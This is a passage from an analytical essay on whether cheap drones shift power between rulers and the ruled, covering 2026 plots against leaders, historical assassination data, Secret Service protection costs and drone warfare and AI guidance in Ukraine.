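The clearest recent case with no sign of state involvement is a plot that never reached its target. According to the Justice Department's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies Related to Plot*, eight men conspired to kill officials and spectators at a cage-fighting show held at the White House on 14 June 2026. Prosecutors say they planned to use drones and snipers. Smyth (2026), in *2 of 8 men charged in alleged plot*, reports that their grievances included government corruption, data centres' heavy water use, and the handling of the Jeffrey Epstein files. Two of the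 men pleaded not guilty in July.

It is uncertain how dangerous the group was. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, reported that the first charging papers mentioned guns and marked maps but no confirmed explosive drones, and far fewer recruits than the plan called for. Smyth and Tucker, in *8 men indicted in planned drone and sniper attack on White House*, also wrote that it was unclear from the court records how close the men had come to carrying out the attack. The mother of a 19-year-old in the group had contacted the police because she was worried about his behaviour online and his gun purchases, according to an FBI affidavit described by Liberty Nation, an opinion site.

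In Hobbes's terms, the search for confederates seems to have put secrecy at risk. If the charges are true, the group still thought it needed many people. On the diffusion view, autonomous drones will remove this need, and rulers will lose one of their oldest protections, which is that plotters talk and their families notice.

Iran is supposedly behind the second plot. On 14 November 2026 the newspaper Israel Hayom reported that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had given the CIA information about Iranian plans to assassinate Trump and senior members of his administration, possibly with explosive drones. The Yeshiva World's *IRAN THREAT* summarises the report, which cites unnamed Israeli and American officials. American agencies already expected Iran to seek revenge for the killing of its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, earlier in the year.

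Iran had a motive, but the public evidence for this particular plan is thin. The accounts mention no arrest or captured drone, and the officials work for two governments that had attacked Iran that February. *Trump Curtails Public Events Amid Iranian Threats* (Mendoza, 2026) reports that, according to Israel Hayom's sources, another Western service had confirmed the information. But the Americans had also asked the Mossad to check material about Iranian plots, so the number of independent sources is unclear. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, said on Fox News that threats from Iran arrived every day, but he did not confirm the drone plan.

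Israel Hayom also reported that the threats had hardened Trump's position on a new agreement with Tehran, even though Iran had shown some flexibility over its nuclear programme. Officials who favour a hard line have reason to say this. But if they are right, a leader who believed that drones could reach him became less willing to offer terms to the people he suspected of sending them, which is the opposite of what the hopeful diffusion view predicts.

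### What 298 assassination attempts show

A handful of attacks cannot show how attempts on leaders usually affect a country. For *Hit or Miss* (2007), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken searched the archives of three American newspapers for every reported attempt on a national leader between 1875 and 2004. They excluded coups, in which the attacker wants the leader's job, and plots that the police uncovered before anyone acted. That left 298 attempts, and the leader died in 59 of them.

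Jones and Olken compared assassination attempts that succeeded with attempts that failed. Comparing countries before and after an assassination would have been misleading, because people try to kill leaders in bad times, when much else is changing. The study focused on 251 "serious" attempts, in which someone used the weapon, and assumed that chance largely decided whether the leader died. Idi Amin of Uganda survived in 1976 because a grenade bounced off his chest and killed bystanders. A bomb in a Munich beer hall missed Hitler in 1939 because bad weather had stopped him flying and he left early to catch a train.

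The assumption looks reasonable because, before the attacks, the countries where the leader died were similar to those where he survived in regime, war, energy use, and the leader's age and time in office. Of the eight comparisons, only population differed noticeably, and one such difference could easily be due to chance.

The choice of weapon made a large difference to who died:

| Weapon | Attempts | Leader killed, among serious attempts | Bystanders killed per attempt | Bystanders wounded per attempt |
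|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | 161 | 31% | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Explosive device | 91 | 7% | 5.8 | 18.2 |
| Knife | 23 | 21% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| All attempts | 298 | 24% | 2.4 | 6.7 |

Bombs were the least effective of these weapons against leaders and hurt by far the most people nearby on average, although a few very bloody attacks raise that average. Attackers still used bombs more and more over the period. Jones and Olken suggest that triggering a bomb remotely lowers the assassin's risk of being caught. An explosive drone also lowers that risk, but in Caracas and Baghdad, as is common with bombs, the leader survived and people around him were hurt.

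The data end in 2004 and have no category for drones, so the 7% of bomb attacks that killed the leader is only a guide to how often drones would. There have been too few recent drone attacks to correct that figure. Drones exploded in four attacks (Caracas, Baghdad, the Kremlin and Caesarea), and no leader died. Four failures in a row would happen about 75% of the time if drones killed leaders as rarely as bombs do, and about 23% of the time even if drones were as deadly as guns. Two of the four leaders weren't there, so the attacks are even weaker evidence of what a drone can do to a leader who is present.

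About a quarter of serious attempts succeeded over those 130 years, with no upward or downward trend, as attackers gained better weapons and leaders gained better guards. A leader's yearly risk of being assassinated fell from nearly 1% in the 1910s to below 0.3%. This somewhat supports Singer's expectation that guards will adapt to drones as they did to cars, although drones could still break the pattern.

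### What follows an attempt on an autocrat

Jones and Olken found that a move to democracy by the following year was 13 percentage points more likely when an attack killed an autocrat than when he survived. Over the next twenty years, the share of leadership changes that followed legal rules was 19 points higher. The difference in democracy remained ten years after the attack but had mostly disappeared after twenty. Killing a democratic leader had no measurable effect on the country's institutions.

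An assassin still cannot choose the successor, but in autocracies the change that follows has tended to go in one direction, probably because so much depends on one person. The effect on war is less consistent, since a leader's death seemed to intensify smaller conflicts and, on weaker evidence, to shorten large ones.

Most attempts fail, however, and comparing successes with failures can't show whether success or failure causes the difference. A leader who survives may arrest his opponents, as Maduro did after the Caracas attack. To separate the effects, Jones and Olken compared years with attempts to similar years without any. They warn that this comparison is more speculative, since attempts do not happen at random. Successful attempts accounted for nearly all of the movement towards democracy. Failed attempts were associated with a drop of about 6 percentage points in the share of lawful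 successions under autocrats, though this could be due to chance.

Combining the two at the usual success rate, they calculate that an attempt on an autocrat raises the chance of democracy by about 3 percentage points and barely changes the share of lawful successions. For a weapon that succeeds as rarely as a bomb, about 7% of the time, their estimates imply almost no gain in democracy and a fall of about 4 percentage points in lawful successions. These last figures are imprecise because they depend on the uncertain estimate for failures. Even so, if cheap drones led to many more attempts, most of them unsuccessful, they would on these estimates bring repression at least as often as reform.

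In smaller wars, failed assassination attempts were associated with a decline in the fighting, and Jones and Olken suggest that the attempts may have frightened leaders into stopping. This estimate, like the one for lawful successions, is not statistically significant, but it is the closest the study comes to evidence that leaders who feel vulnerable will behave better.

### The cost and politics of protection

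The United States publishes more than most countries about how it guards its leaders. The Secret Service protects the president, the vice president, their families, former presidents, major candidates and visiting heads of government. Axios' *Secret Service threat cases soar 40%* (2026) reported the rise in threats in July. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an October CBS interview in which the service's director, Sean Curran, said it had received 10,000 threat cases so far that year. Many of these case files involve nothing close to an attack. Curran attributed the increase to the influence of social media and to how easily people can now find information and reach one another.

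The quote in the interview's headline came from his deputy, Matthew Quinn. CBS News' *Secret Service's deputy head says drone swarms are a "huge problem"* describes the agency as still working out how to handle drone attacks. Quinn said that Secret Service teams had been to the front in Ukraine to learn. 凤凰网's *除了白宫新任发言人，美国特勤局副局长也要离职* (2026), a Chinese report based on American coverage, says that he retired from the service in 2021, became a senior vice president at Fortem Technologies, which makes counter-drone systems, and returned in 2025 at Curran's request. Five days after the interview, he announced that he was leaving again. Much of what the public hears about the danger comes from people who have worked in the industry that sells defenses against it, though this doesn't make Quinn's warning wrong.

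The Secret Service's yearly budget grew from $1.84 billion in 2015 to $3.4 billion in 2025, according to *Secret Service* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Congress added $231 million in September 2024, two months after a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania.

Most of this growth seems to have come from guarding more people, rather than from new dangers such as drones. Between 2015 and 2025, spending on protective operations rose from $920 million to $1.43 billion, while the average number of people under full-time protection rose from 30 to 43. Spending per person therefore went from about $31 million to $33 million, which is a fall after inflation. These per-person figures are rough, because the same money also guards the White House and foreign visitors, and other parts of the budget help pay for protection.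 Drones may yet make each leader much more expensive to protect, but they had not visibly done so by 2025.

GAO mainly criticized how the agency learns from incidents. The agency recorded 83 security incidents in eleven years and changed its protection policies after 25 of them. Three incidents before 2024 involved drones. One drone accidentally touched Barack Obama's motorcade, another flew over a Bernie Sanders rally, and several that alarmed agents at the 2021 inauguration turned out to belong to another government agency. The agency did not adopt a policy on civilian drones after any of these incidents, and nobody recorded why. The Butler gunman later used a drone to survey the site, though he did all the harm with a rifle.

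Two senior Democrats in the House of Representatives had asked for the report. The Department of Homeland Security accepted the recommendations but complained that GAO had left out the agency's efforts to keep its policies up to date. Nathan Tranquilli, who signed the report, was sympathetic and told the Associated Press that the Secret Service has a "zero fail mission" (Bedayn, 2026, *GAO finds Secret Service left drone threats unaddressed before Trump assassination attempt*). Such a mission gives an agency strong reason to ask for more equipment and more distance from crowds, because people will blame the guards if a president dies, but hardly anyone will blame them for having him speak indoors.

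The Secret Service has expanded its counter-drone work quickly since Butler. At a budget hearing in April 2026, Curran said that the agency was "looking at kinetic solutions", meaning ways to stop a drone physically, according to Nextgov's *Secret Service is embracing new solutions to combat malicious drones, director says* (2026). The agency also flies many more drones of its own. ABC News' *Trump says his ballroom will house a drone port* (2026) reports that surveillance drones became commonplace at campaign rallies and large White House events in the weeks after the shooting, so the government may now be filming people who go to hear a candidate.

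The same article shows how the threat can be used to justify unrelated projects. Trump wanted to build a large ballroom at the White House, but lower courts had blocked the work. He told the Supreme Court that the building was necessary to protect the area from air attacks because its roof would have a port for launching drones. His AI-generated pictures showed rows of large armed drones, which specialists called outlandish. The Secret Service already had a small station next door for unarmed camera drones. Trump has since used a similar security argument for a monumental arch near Arlington National Cemetery.

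The armed forces may have asked for more drone capacity, as Trump says. The White House has not explained what the port would do, so outsiders cannot judge whether the ballroom is mainly for defence or mainly for entertaining. Secrecy about protection is often justified, so a leader can cite protection as a reason for almost anything.

### Leaders move indoors

Israel Hayom reports in its account of the Iranian plot that three cabinet secretaries moved to military bases, senior officials appeared outdoors less often, and Trump's outdoor appearances fell significantly after the midterm elections.

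The evidence for a lasting retreat is weaker than those reports suggest. The elections took place on 3 November, eleven days before the article, and presidents hold fewer rallies once a campaign ends and the weather turns cold. GAO's figures show no retreat in the years just before. In 2024 and 2025, the Secret Service covered an average of 6,947 visits a year by the people it protects, compared with 4,792 between 2020 and 2023, when the pandemic kept many of them at home. In July 2026, the White House correspondents prepared to hold their annual dinner again, three months after a gunman broke up the first attempt. Curran said agents were treating it like any other place the president visits.

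In December 2024, less than two months after the drone hit his house, Netanyahu began testifying at his corruption trial in an underground courtroom in Tel Aviv. The court had moved the hearings there for security reasons.

If leaders do withdraw from the public, that could weaken the hopeful version of the argument about mutual vulnerability, which needs a ruler who knows what the people want and gives them some of it. A ruler who lives on a base and speaks to invited audiences meets fewer people who might tell him that he is unpopular, and more people whose job is to warn him about threats. Fear may make him want to know more about his subjects, but he can use surveillance to learn about them without talking to them. In a democracy, voters get fewer chances to heckle, ask a question or see for themselves whether an ageing leader can still do the job.

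### Safety for a few

The Secret Service guarded 43 people full-time on average in 2025. The US Marshals Service, which protects judges and some officials, guarded another 20, and the State Department's security service guarded five. That makes 68 people in a country of about 340 million. Some state governors and members of Congress have their own guards, and very rich people hire them, but only a tiny number of people have any real defence against a drone.

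Protection depends on office as well as money. Private citizens in the United States cannot legally jam or shoot down drones, so even billionaires rely mostly on walls, warning systems and the police. Officeholders get the strongest protection, and the president can extend it to others by memorandum or withdraw some of it. In January 2025 Trump ended the Secret Service detail of John Bolton, his former national security adviser and by then a critic, although American prosecutors had charged an Iranian officer with trying to have Bolton killed. The threat of assassination gives a ruler power over rivals whose protection he controls, even if it weakens him in other ways.

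Protection for a leader sometimes also covers the people nearby. According to Newsroom America's summary, the Secret Service used jamming equipment to bring down a drone at the Army–Navy football game in Baltimore in December 2025. The equipment protected everyone in the stadium because the president was there, and it presumably left when he did. The same CBS programme cited a United Nations count of more than 1,000 civilians killed by drones in Sudan in the first five months of 2026.

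## Cheap drones on the Ukrainian front

The drone attacks from Caracas to Caesarea killed no leaders. The Ukrainian government counts about a thousand Russian soldiers killed or wounded by its drones each day in 2026. The war in Ukraine has produced more evidence about cheap drones than any other, but nearly all of it concerns soldiers and military equipment, and both sides are states.

### From workshops to state orders

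When Russia invaded in February 2022, some Ukrainian soldiers and volunteers already knew small drones from eight years of fighting in the Donbas. They used shop-bought camera drones to find targets and correct artillery fire. Hobbyists who raced FPV drones began turning them into weapons, volunteers assembled them in flats and small workshops, and charities raised the money. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army, reports that seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022.

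Ukraine then needed FPV drones urgently because it was short of shells. In the winter of 2023–24 the US Congress held up military aid for months, and Ukrainian gunners rationed their shells while Russian guns fired several times as many. An FPV drone costs a few hundred dollars, less than a modern artillery shell, and its pilot can chase a moving car with it. But it carries far less explosive than a shell, and bad weather or jamming can stop it, so the army used drones partly because it lacked shells.

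In December 2023 Zelensky promised that Ukraine would make a million drones the following year, and many people doubted it. The government cut import duties on parts and let manufacturers earn more. In 2024 it set up the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the armed forces that only operates drones. Molloy reports that by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year, about 900 times as many as in 2022, and that the army was using more than 200,000 drones a month.

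No audited total exists for 2026. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that in July Zelensky put production at 10 million drones a year and set a target of 20 million. In November Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimated in an interview that Ukraine would make 8 to 9 million FPV drones this year, in addition to other types of drone (РБК-Україна, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, 2026). The two figures are compatible, but both men have reason to present production optimistically.

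The defence ministry's procurement figures are narrower and probably more reliable. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports that by October 2026 the ministry's agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. The ministry counted contracts and deliveries, not production as in the headline. It partly credited foreign partners. The European Union had paid out €1.2 billion for drones and missiles that week, and Ukraine had yet to use another €15.4 billion of the EU defence support available to it by the end of the year.

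Russia has expanded its drone production just as fast. Ukraine's General Staff said that Russia planned to make more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than the year before.

### Strikes, hits and casualties

People who say that drones do 80% or 95% of the fighting are often measuring different things, such as strikes, hits or casualties. A strike is an attack, whether or not it succeeds. A hit is a successful strike, and the target may be a dugout, a lorry or another drone. A casualty is a person killed or wounded.

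The highest figure comes from Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until earlier this year, who said in September that drones accounted for over 95% of strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). In June, while still minister, he had said over 90%. РБК-Україна's *Українські дрони від початку року уразили 800 тисяч ворожих цілей* (2026) reported this as a share of Russian losses, but the news site Glavnoe reported it as a share of hits. The difference matters because most hits are not on people. Fedorov counted more than 800,000 targets hit since January and about 167,000 soldiers killed or badly wounded, roughly one for every five targets.

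Molloy gives lower shares, of about 80% of battlefield casualties and 60 to 70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed.

The defence ministry also publishes a running count of casualties. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) gives 302,000 Russian casualties from drones between 1 January and 25 October, with full months ranging from about 26,000 to 34,000. Crews upload a video of each strike to DELTA, the army's battlefield software. Brave1, a government agency for defence technology, checks the video. Confirmed hits earn units points that they can exchange for equipment, which gives crews a reason to film everything and to claim as much as the checkers will accept.

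The Unmanned Systems Forces count only their own crews' hits. They reported hitting 20,002 Russian soldiers in November and 50,266 over the autumn, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). Their September figure was about 41% of the ministry's total for that month, so drone crews elsewhere in the armed forces accounted for most of the rest. Not every soldier hit is killed. On a record day in November, the force reported hitting 806 soldiers, of whom 295 died, according to NV's *Ukraine’s drone forces report record 806 Russian troops hit in one day* (2026).

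The General Staff estimates Russian losses from all causes. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November* (2026) gives the General Staff's latest monthly figure, which includes killed and wounded.

These official counts are hard to reconcile. The ministry's October figure comes to about 1,100 drone casualties a day, and the General Staff's November figure to about 2,270 a day from all causes. If both figures are taken at face value, drones cause about half of Russian casualties, well short of 80 or 90%. Part of the gap may arise because November was busier than October. The video count also misses casualties that weren't filmed and probably leaves out light wounds, and the General Staff's estimate may be too high. All these numbers come from one side in the war, and neither government says how many of its own soldiers enemy drones have killed. Drones almost certainly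 cause more casualties than any other weapon on this front, but nobody outside the two armies can give an exact share.

### The zone where movement is deadly

Surveillance drones watch the ground near the front almost continuously, and FPV crews can attack what they see within minutes. By 2025 soldiers commonly described a zone 10 to 20 kilometres deep on each side in which anyone who moves may die, and it has been widening. Firsov says that a brigade or battalion commander now watches on screens who is moving where, and that an FPV drone can catch up with practically anyone. Both sides face this danger, and Molloy reports that Ukrainian soldiers call Russian FPV drones their "biggest threat" and struggle even to get in and out of their own trenches.

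For centuries, attackers have tried to break through by gathering more force at one point than the defender has there. On the Ukrainian front, surveillance crews can see a column of vehicles assembling long before it arrives, and dozens of drone crews can target it. Firsov says the Russians attacked in groups of 30 to 50 men early in the war and now attack in groups of two to four.

Small groups can still take ground, but slowly and with heavy losses. Livingstone (2026) reports in *'We don't have infantry'* that Fedorov claimed Russia was losing 156 soldiers for each square kilometre it took in the Donetsk region. Fedorov wanted to raise this above 200, which he called "a level of losses at which further advance becomes impossible". Russian troops were still attacking towards the Donetsk cities of Kramatorsk and Sloviansk that November, so either Ukraine had not reached the target or Fedorov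 had underestimated the losses the Russian command would accept.

The defending line is also very thin. Livingstone found front-line units at 50 to 60% of their proper strength, and some at 30%. In some sectors no more than twelve fighters held five to ten kilometres. Drones and ground robots bring them food and ammunition, because a lorry would not survive the trip. Attackers can slip between these scattered positions, especially in poor visibility. When Russian troops attacked in fog on 13 November 2026, the Unmanned Systems Forces reported hitting 437, down from 688 the day before (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*).

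### A $400 drone and a $19 million helicopter

In July 2026 the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall said that one of its $400 FPV drones had destroyed a Russian Mi-28 attack helicopter worth $19 million. *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) reports that the commander of the Unmanned Systems Forces confirmed it. The cost-exchange ratio is 47,500 to 1. Germany has paid for 50,000 drones from the same company. If they all cost $400, the order came to $20 million, slightly more than the value of the helicopter.

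The helicopter calculation is correct but misleading, because it counts only the drone that worked. Most FPV drones never reach a target. Crews lose them to jamming, faults, weather and bad luck. A fairer estimate divides the number of drones made by the number of casualties. If Ukraine makes 8.5 million FPV drones this year at a steady rate, it had made about 7 million by 25 October, when the ministry had counted 302,000 casualties. That is about 23 drones, or $9,000, for each casualty. The estimate is crude, since some of those drones were still in storage, many hit vehicles or buildings, and other types of drone caused some of the casualties. Even so, it is a better guide to what a buyer gets for the money than the helicopter example.

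A lone buyer who pays $400 for a drone also doesn't get the people, information and communications that Ukrainian forces rely on. Someone trained the pilot, and someone else had to find the helicopter, usually with a more expensive drone. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations, concludes that Ukrainian forces could not keep up their present pace without commercial satellite services, including tens of thousands of communication terminals.

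Even an accurate cost ratio has to be compared with what each side can afford. Russia's economy is roughly ten times the size of Ukraine's. If every dollar Ukraine spent destroyed ten dollars' worth of Russian equipment, the two countries would lose about the same share of their wealth.

The cost ratio can also favour the defender. Early in the war, Ukraine fired expensive missiles at Shahed drones. Ukrainian crews now also shoot them down with small interceptor drones. A charity that buys these interceptors puts their price below $2,000, at most a tenth of the price of a Shahed. Sensors, crews and missed interceptions add to the cost of defence, and Kostiuk and colleagues describe the overall result as relative parity. One premise of the diffusion view is that stopping a cheap drone usually costs more than sending it. This held in Ukraine in 2022 but holds less well now.

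### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones, which lorries had carried deep into Russia. One base was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The targets included the bombers that launch cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities. Zelensky said the operation, called Spider's Web, had taken a year, six months and nine days to prepare.

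The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and done $7 billion of damage. American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. Analysts identified about a dozen wrecks, mostly bombers, in satellite photographs. Russia's defence ministry admitted that aircraft had caught fire at two bases, and a deputy foreign minister said that they were damaged and that Russia would repair them. These claims are partly compatible, because a drone can hit an aircraft without destroying it and satellite photographs do not show light damage. Confirmed losses are about a quarter of the number of aircraft that Ukraine claimed to have hit.

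Losing a dozen bombers is serious because Russia no longer makes those types. In November 2026, Militarnyi reported an estimate by the analyst AviVector that 24 of Russia's 55 prewar Tu-95MS bombers were still operational. Age and lack of spare parts probably explain some of that decline.

Spider's Web comes closer than anything else in this war to Hobbes's "secret machination". A few people with cheap machines destroyed some of the most valuable weapons of a nuclear power, on bases far from the front. But they worked for a state intelligence service that could pay for eighteen months of preparation and run agents inside Russia, and the drones were probably the cheapest part of the operation.

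The operation did not obviously change Russia's terms either. Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Istanbul the next day and agreed to exchange prisoners and bodies, but not to stop fighting. Russia kept launching missiles at Ukrainian cities.

### The hider-finder theory

In spring 2022, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues published *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, the best-known academic case against the idea that drones help the weak. They started from the political scientist Stephen Biddle's account of land warfare. Shortly before the First World War, guns became so fast and accurate that troops in the open could not survive. Armies that learned to spread out, take cover and combine different weapons did much better than those that did not.

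Calcara and colleagues argued that from the 1960s, radar and guided missiles allowed each side in an air war to destroy usually whatever it could see. Each side therefore had to find the enemy while staying hidden, which they called a hider-finder competition. An air-defence crew must switch on its radar to search the sky, but the signal gives away its position. An aircraft has almost nothing to hide behind, and a little damage can bring it down. Success therefore depends on trained people and supporting equipment such as jammers, radar and surveillance aircraft, which poor countries and rebels mostly lack.

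They reasoned that if drones had revolutionised war, drones would get through air defences, weaker sides would turn to them and benefit most, and close combat would become unnecessary. They looked for these effects in three conflicts.

In Libya in 2019 and 2020, the government in Tripoli lost 22 of its 24 drones. Twelve new ones from Turkey did not improve its position, but it recovered after Turkey also sent air-defence missiles, jamming equipment and skilled crews. Foreigners made, supplied and flew every drone on both sides.

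In the Syrian civil war, rebels and the Islamic State did limited damage with small drones, and Russian forces disabled more than 150 drones between 2018 and 2020. Turkey's large drones were much more effective in Idlib in early 2020, when Turkish forces combined them with jamming and artillery against poorly trained Syrian crews. Turkey lost its advantage once the Syrians became more careful about their communications.

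Azerbaijan's drones destroyed so much Armenian equipment in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh that the war looked like the best evidence that drones had revolutionized warfare. But Azerbaijan was richer and had Turkish help, and Armenian troops moved in daylight, in the open, without layered air defence. The most important battle, for the city of Shusha, took place in fog that kept the drones away. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces soldiers reached the city on foot and fought some 2,000 defenders at close range.

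Calcara and colleagues concluded that drones had not favoured attackers, made weak and strong militaries equal, or ended close combat. Drones worked when skilled people used them together with ordinary forces. The article warned that drones alone would not make up for Ukraine's military inferiority to Russia.

The study covers only large drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms and stay in the air for many hours, a limit stated in a footnote. Calcara and colleagues mentioned the small commercial drones of the Islamic State and Hezbollah only to point out how little those drones could do.

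### How the theory has fared since 2022

The war in Ukraine supports the theory for large drones. The Bayraktar TB2 became famous in the first weeks of the invasion, when Russian air defence was disorganised. Once Russian crews got organised, the TB2 largely disappeared from the front.

The hider-finder theory fits FPV drones less well, because it assumes that an aircraft is worth saving and that heavy losses will therefore stop an air campaign. An FPV pilot expects to lose the drone every time. Radar and missiles cannot stop hundreds of thousands of drones a month, because missiles are too few and far too expensive. Defenders turned to jamming instead, and in 2024 both armies began to use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and need no radio link. Kostiuk and colleagues conclude that jamming is useless against these drones, so soldiers have gone back to guns, physical barriers and interceptor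 drones.

The theory failed most clearly in predicting who would use drones. Calcara and colleagues expected the stronger side to rely on them more, and reported that the losing sides in the three wars they studied had not turned to them. Ukraine, the weaker side, turned to drones when it ran short of shells and soldiers. Although it had almost no navy, it also used remotely controlled boats, aerial drones and missiles to push back Russia's Black Sea Fleet and keep its own export routes open. Kostiuk and colleagues say that this falls short of control of the sea, but it is about the strongest evidence that cheap machines can narrow the gap between unequal states.

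Russia, the stronger side, caught up. It used fibre-optic drones in large numbers before Ukraine did, and formed specialist units, known as Rubikon, to hunt Ukrainian drone crews and cut supply roads. Both countries now make FPV drones by the million. A weaker army can gain an advantage by using a new weapon first, but only until the enemy copies it, which in this war has often taken months. After that, Russia's larger population and economy matter again.

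The theory is more accurate about attack and defence, but not for the reason its supporters gave. They expected air defences to stop attacking drones, whereas in Ukraine drones have mostly helped defenders by making it very dangerous to advance. Close combat is rarer but still happens because, as Firsov says, the Russians can take territory only by sending infantry. Biddle's account would also predict the use of assault groups of two to four men, since troops in groups that small are dispersed almost as much as possible.

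Molloy calls the change a structural shift in warfare. Her study draws on interviews with 38 people, mostly soldiers, officials and people in the drone business, who might be expected to think so, but the casualty figures support her claim even if heavily discounted. It is fair to call the change a revolution for soldiers near the front, but it does not mean that a weak party can do without an army.

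### An army, an industry and foreign money

Ukraine is weak only compared with Russia. It has one of the largest armies in Europe, an old aerospace industry and many programmers and engineers. Its allies paid for much of the expansion, which gives them influence over how Ukraine fights. In October 2026, for instance, Trump publicly demanded that Zelensky stop attacking Russian refineries, as the Kyiv Independent reported.

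A rebel movement could probably repeat the volunteer phase of 2022, when all of Ukraine made about 5,000 drones. That many drones would be dangerous in the hands of assassins, but Ukraine's army would use them up in less than a day at its 2025 rate. The millions of drones that hold the front require factories, steady funding and an organisation that can train crews and supply them under fire. Ukraine's experience is therefore weak evidence that cheap drones let small groups defeat a government's army, and it provides almost no evidence about whether a small group could kill one well-guarded person.

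The war in Ukraine also gives the concentration view some support, since machines have made the government less dependent on willing soldiers. In January 2026 Fedorov said that about 200,000 Ukrainian soldiers were absent without leave and around 2 million men were avoiding mobilisation. In earlier wars, a shortage of soldiers on this scale might have forced a government to make peace or offer soldiers much better terms. Ukraine has partly made up for the shortage with drones. According to Radio Svoboda, the Unmanned Systems Forces had 2.5% of the army's personnel in June 2026 and claimed 35% of its hits on enemy targets.

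Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion, and many people who avoid the army still want Ukraine to win. But a dictator could also use drones in place of soldiers to continue a war that hardly anyone supported. Drones have not fully replaced soldiers in Ukraine, where analysts estimate the army is still short 300,000 people. The drones also depend on pilots, mechanics and soldiers who protect the crews, and any of these people can desert. Terminal guidance has begun to reduce the skill that pilots need.

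## Autonomous guidance and the cost of a hit

Both armies turned to onboard guidance mainly because of jamming. An unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in the summer of 2024 that hit rates for manually flown drones had fallen to 30–50%, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who joined a Ukrainian FPV team late that year, finished his tour "a bit disillusioned" with a weapon that jamming could easily throw off course. Axe (2026) quotes him in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* and argues that AI guidance has since largely solved the problem.

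Fibre-optic cable is an alternative to onboard guidance for overcoming jamming, and some units use it more. Fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) gives the defence ministry's figures for the first four months of the year, when the prices of key components swung sharply. Because a pilot still has to control a cabled drone until the end of its flight, the cable does nothing about the shortage of good pilots. Onboard guidance helps with both the shortage and the jamming, so it matters more to the argument about rulers and ruled.

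### What the software does and what a person decides

For drones that fly up to 200 kilometres behind the front, Ukraine's defence ministry says planning software chooses a route before launch and an operator flies the drone to the target area (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, 2026). Onboard software then navigates by comparing the ground below with stored satellite pictures, recognises military equipment by its appearance, and steers the final approach. Russian crews have painted vehicles with zebra stripes to confuse the recognition software. On short-range FPV drones, the automated part of the flight may be only the last 500 metres.

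A person normally still chooses the target or approves the strike. Kostiuk and colleagues found that Ukrainian forces used AI mostly to speed up analysis and ease the pilot's work, while people kept control of lethal decisions. Maria Varenikova of the New York Times watched the manufacturer SkyFall test its systems, and JL (2026) reposted her report as *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*. SkyFall's software detected a decoy Shahed long before the pilot could have. The pilot set the interceptor to follow it, let go of the controls, and pressed a button for the final attack. In another test, a drone's targeting system locked on to an employee posing as a Russian soldier, then waited for the pilot's order.

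Varenikova judged that drones now need human confirmation for ethical rather than technological reasons, although software still struggles to tell friendly troops from enemies. If so, a drone with terminal guidance can differ from an autonomous weapon only in that a person must press a button to confirm.

Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found no full autonomy on the battlefield in a study of Ukraine published in March 2025, but a year later its *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reached this conclusion about the V2U. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found enough computing power to run AI software but none of the radio parts an operator would need to control them. The missing parts show that nobody could steer the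 drone in flight, but they don't prove that it selects its own targets, since a drone sent to a fixed location wouldn't need a radio either. The evidence for target selection comes from how the V2U behaved in combat, including in groups that seemed to coordinate by visual markings. Russia has kept developing it even though it has killed or injured civilians.

### How many drones have it

Onboard guidance was rare in 2024. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones that year and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated the army wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025. There is no public count of how many had it.

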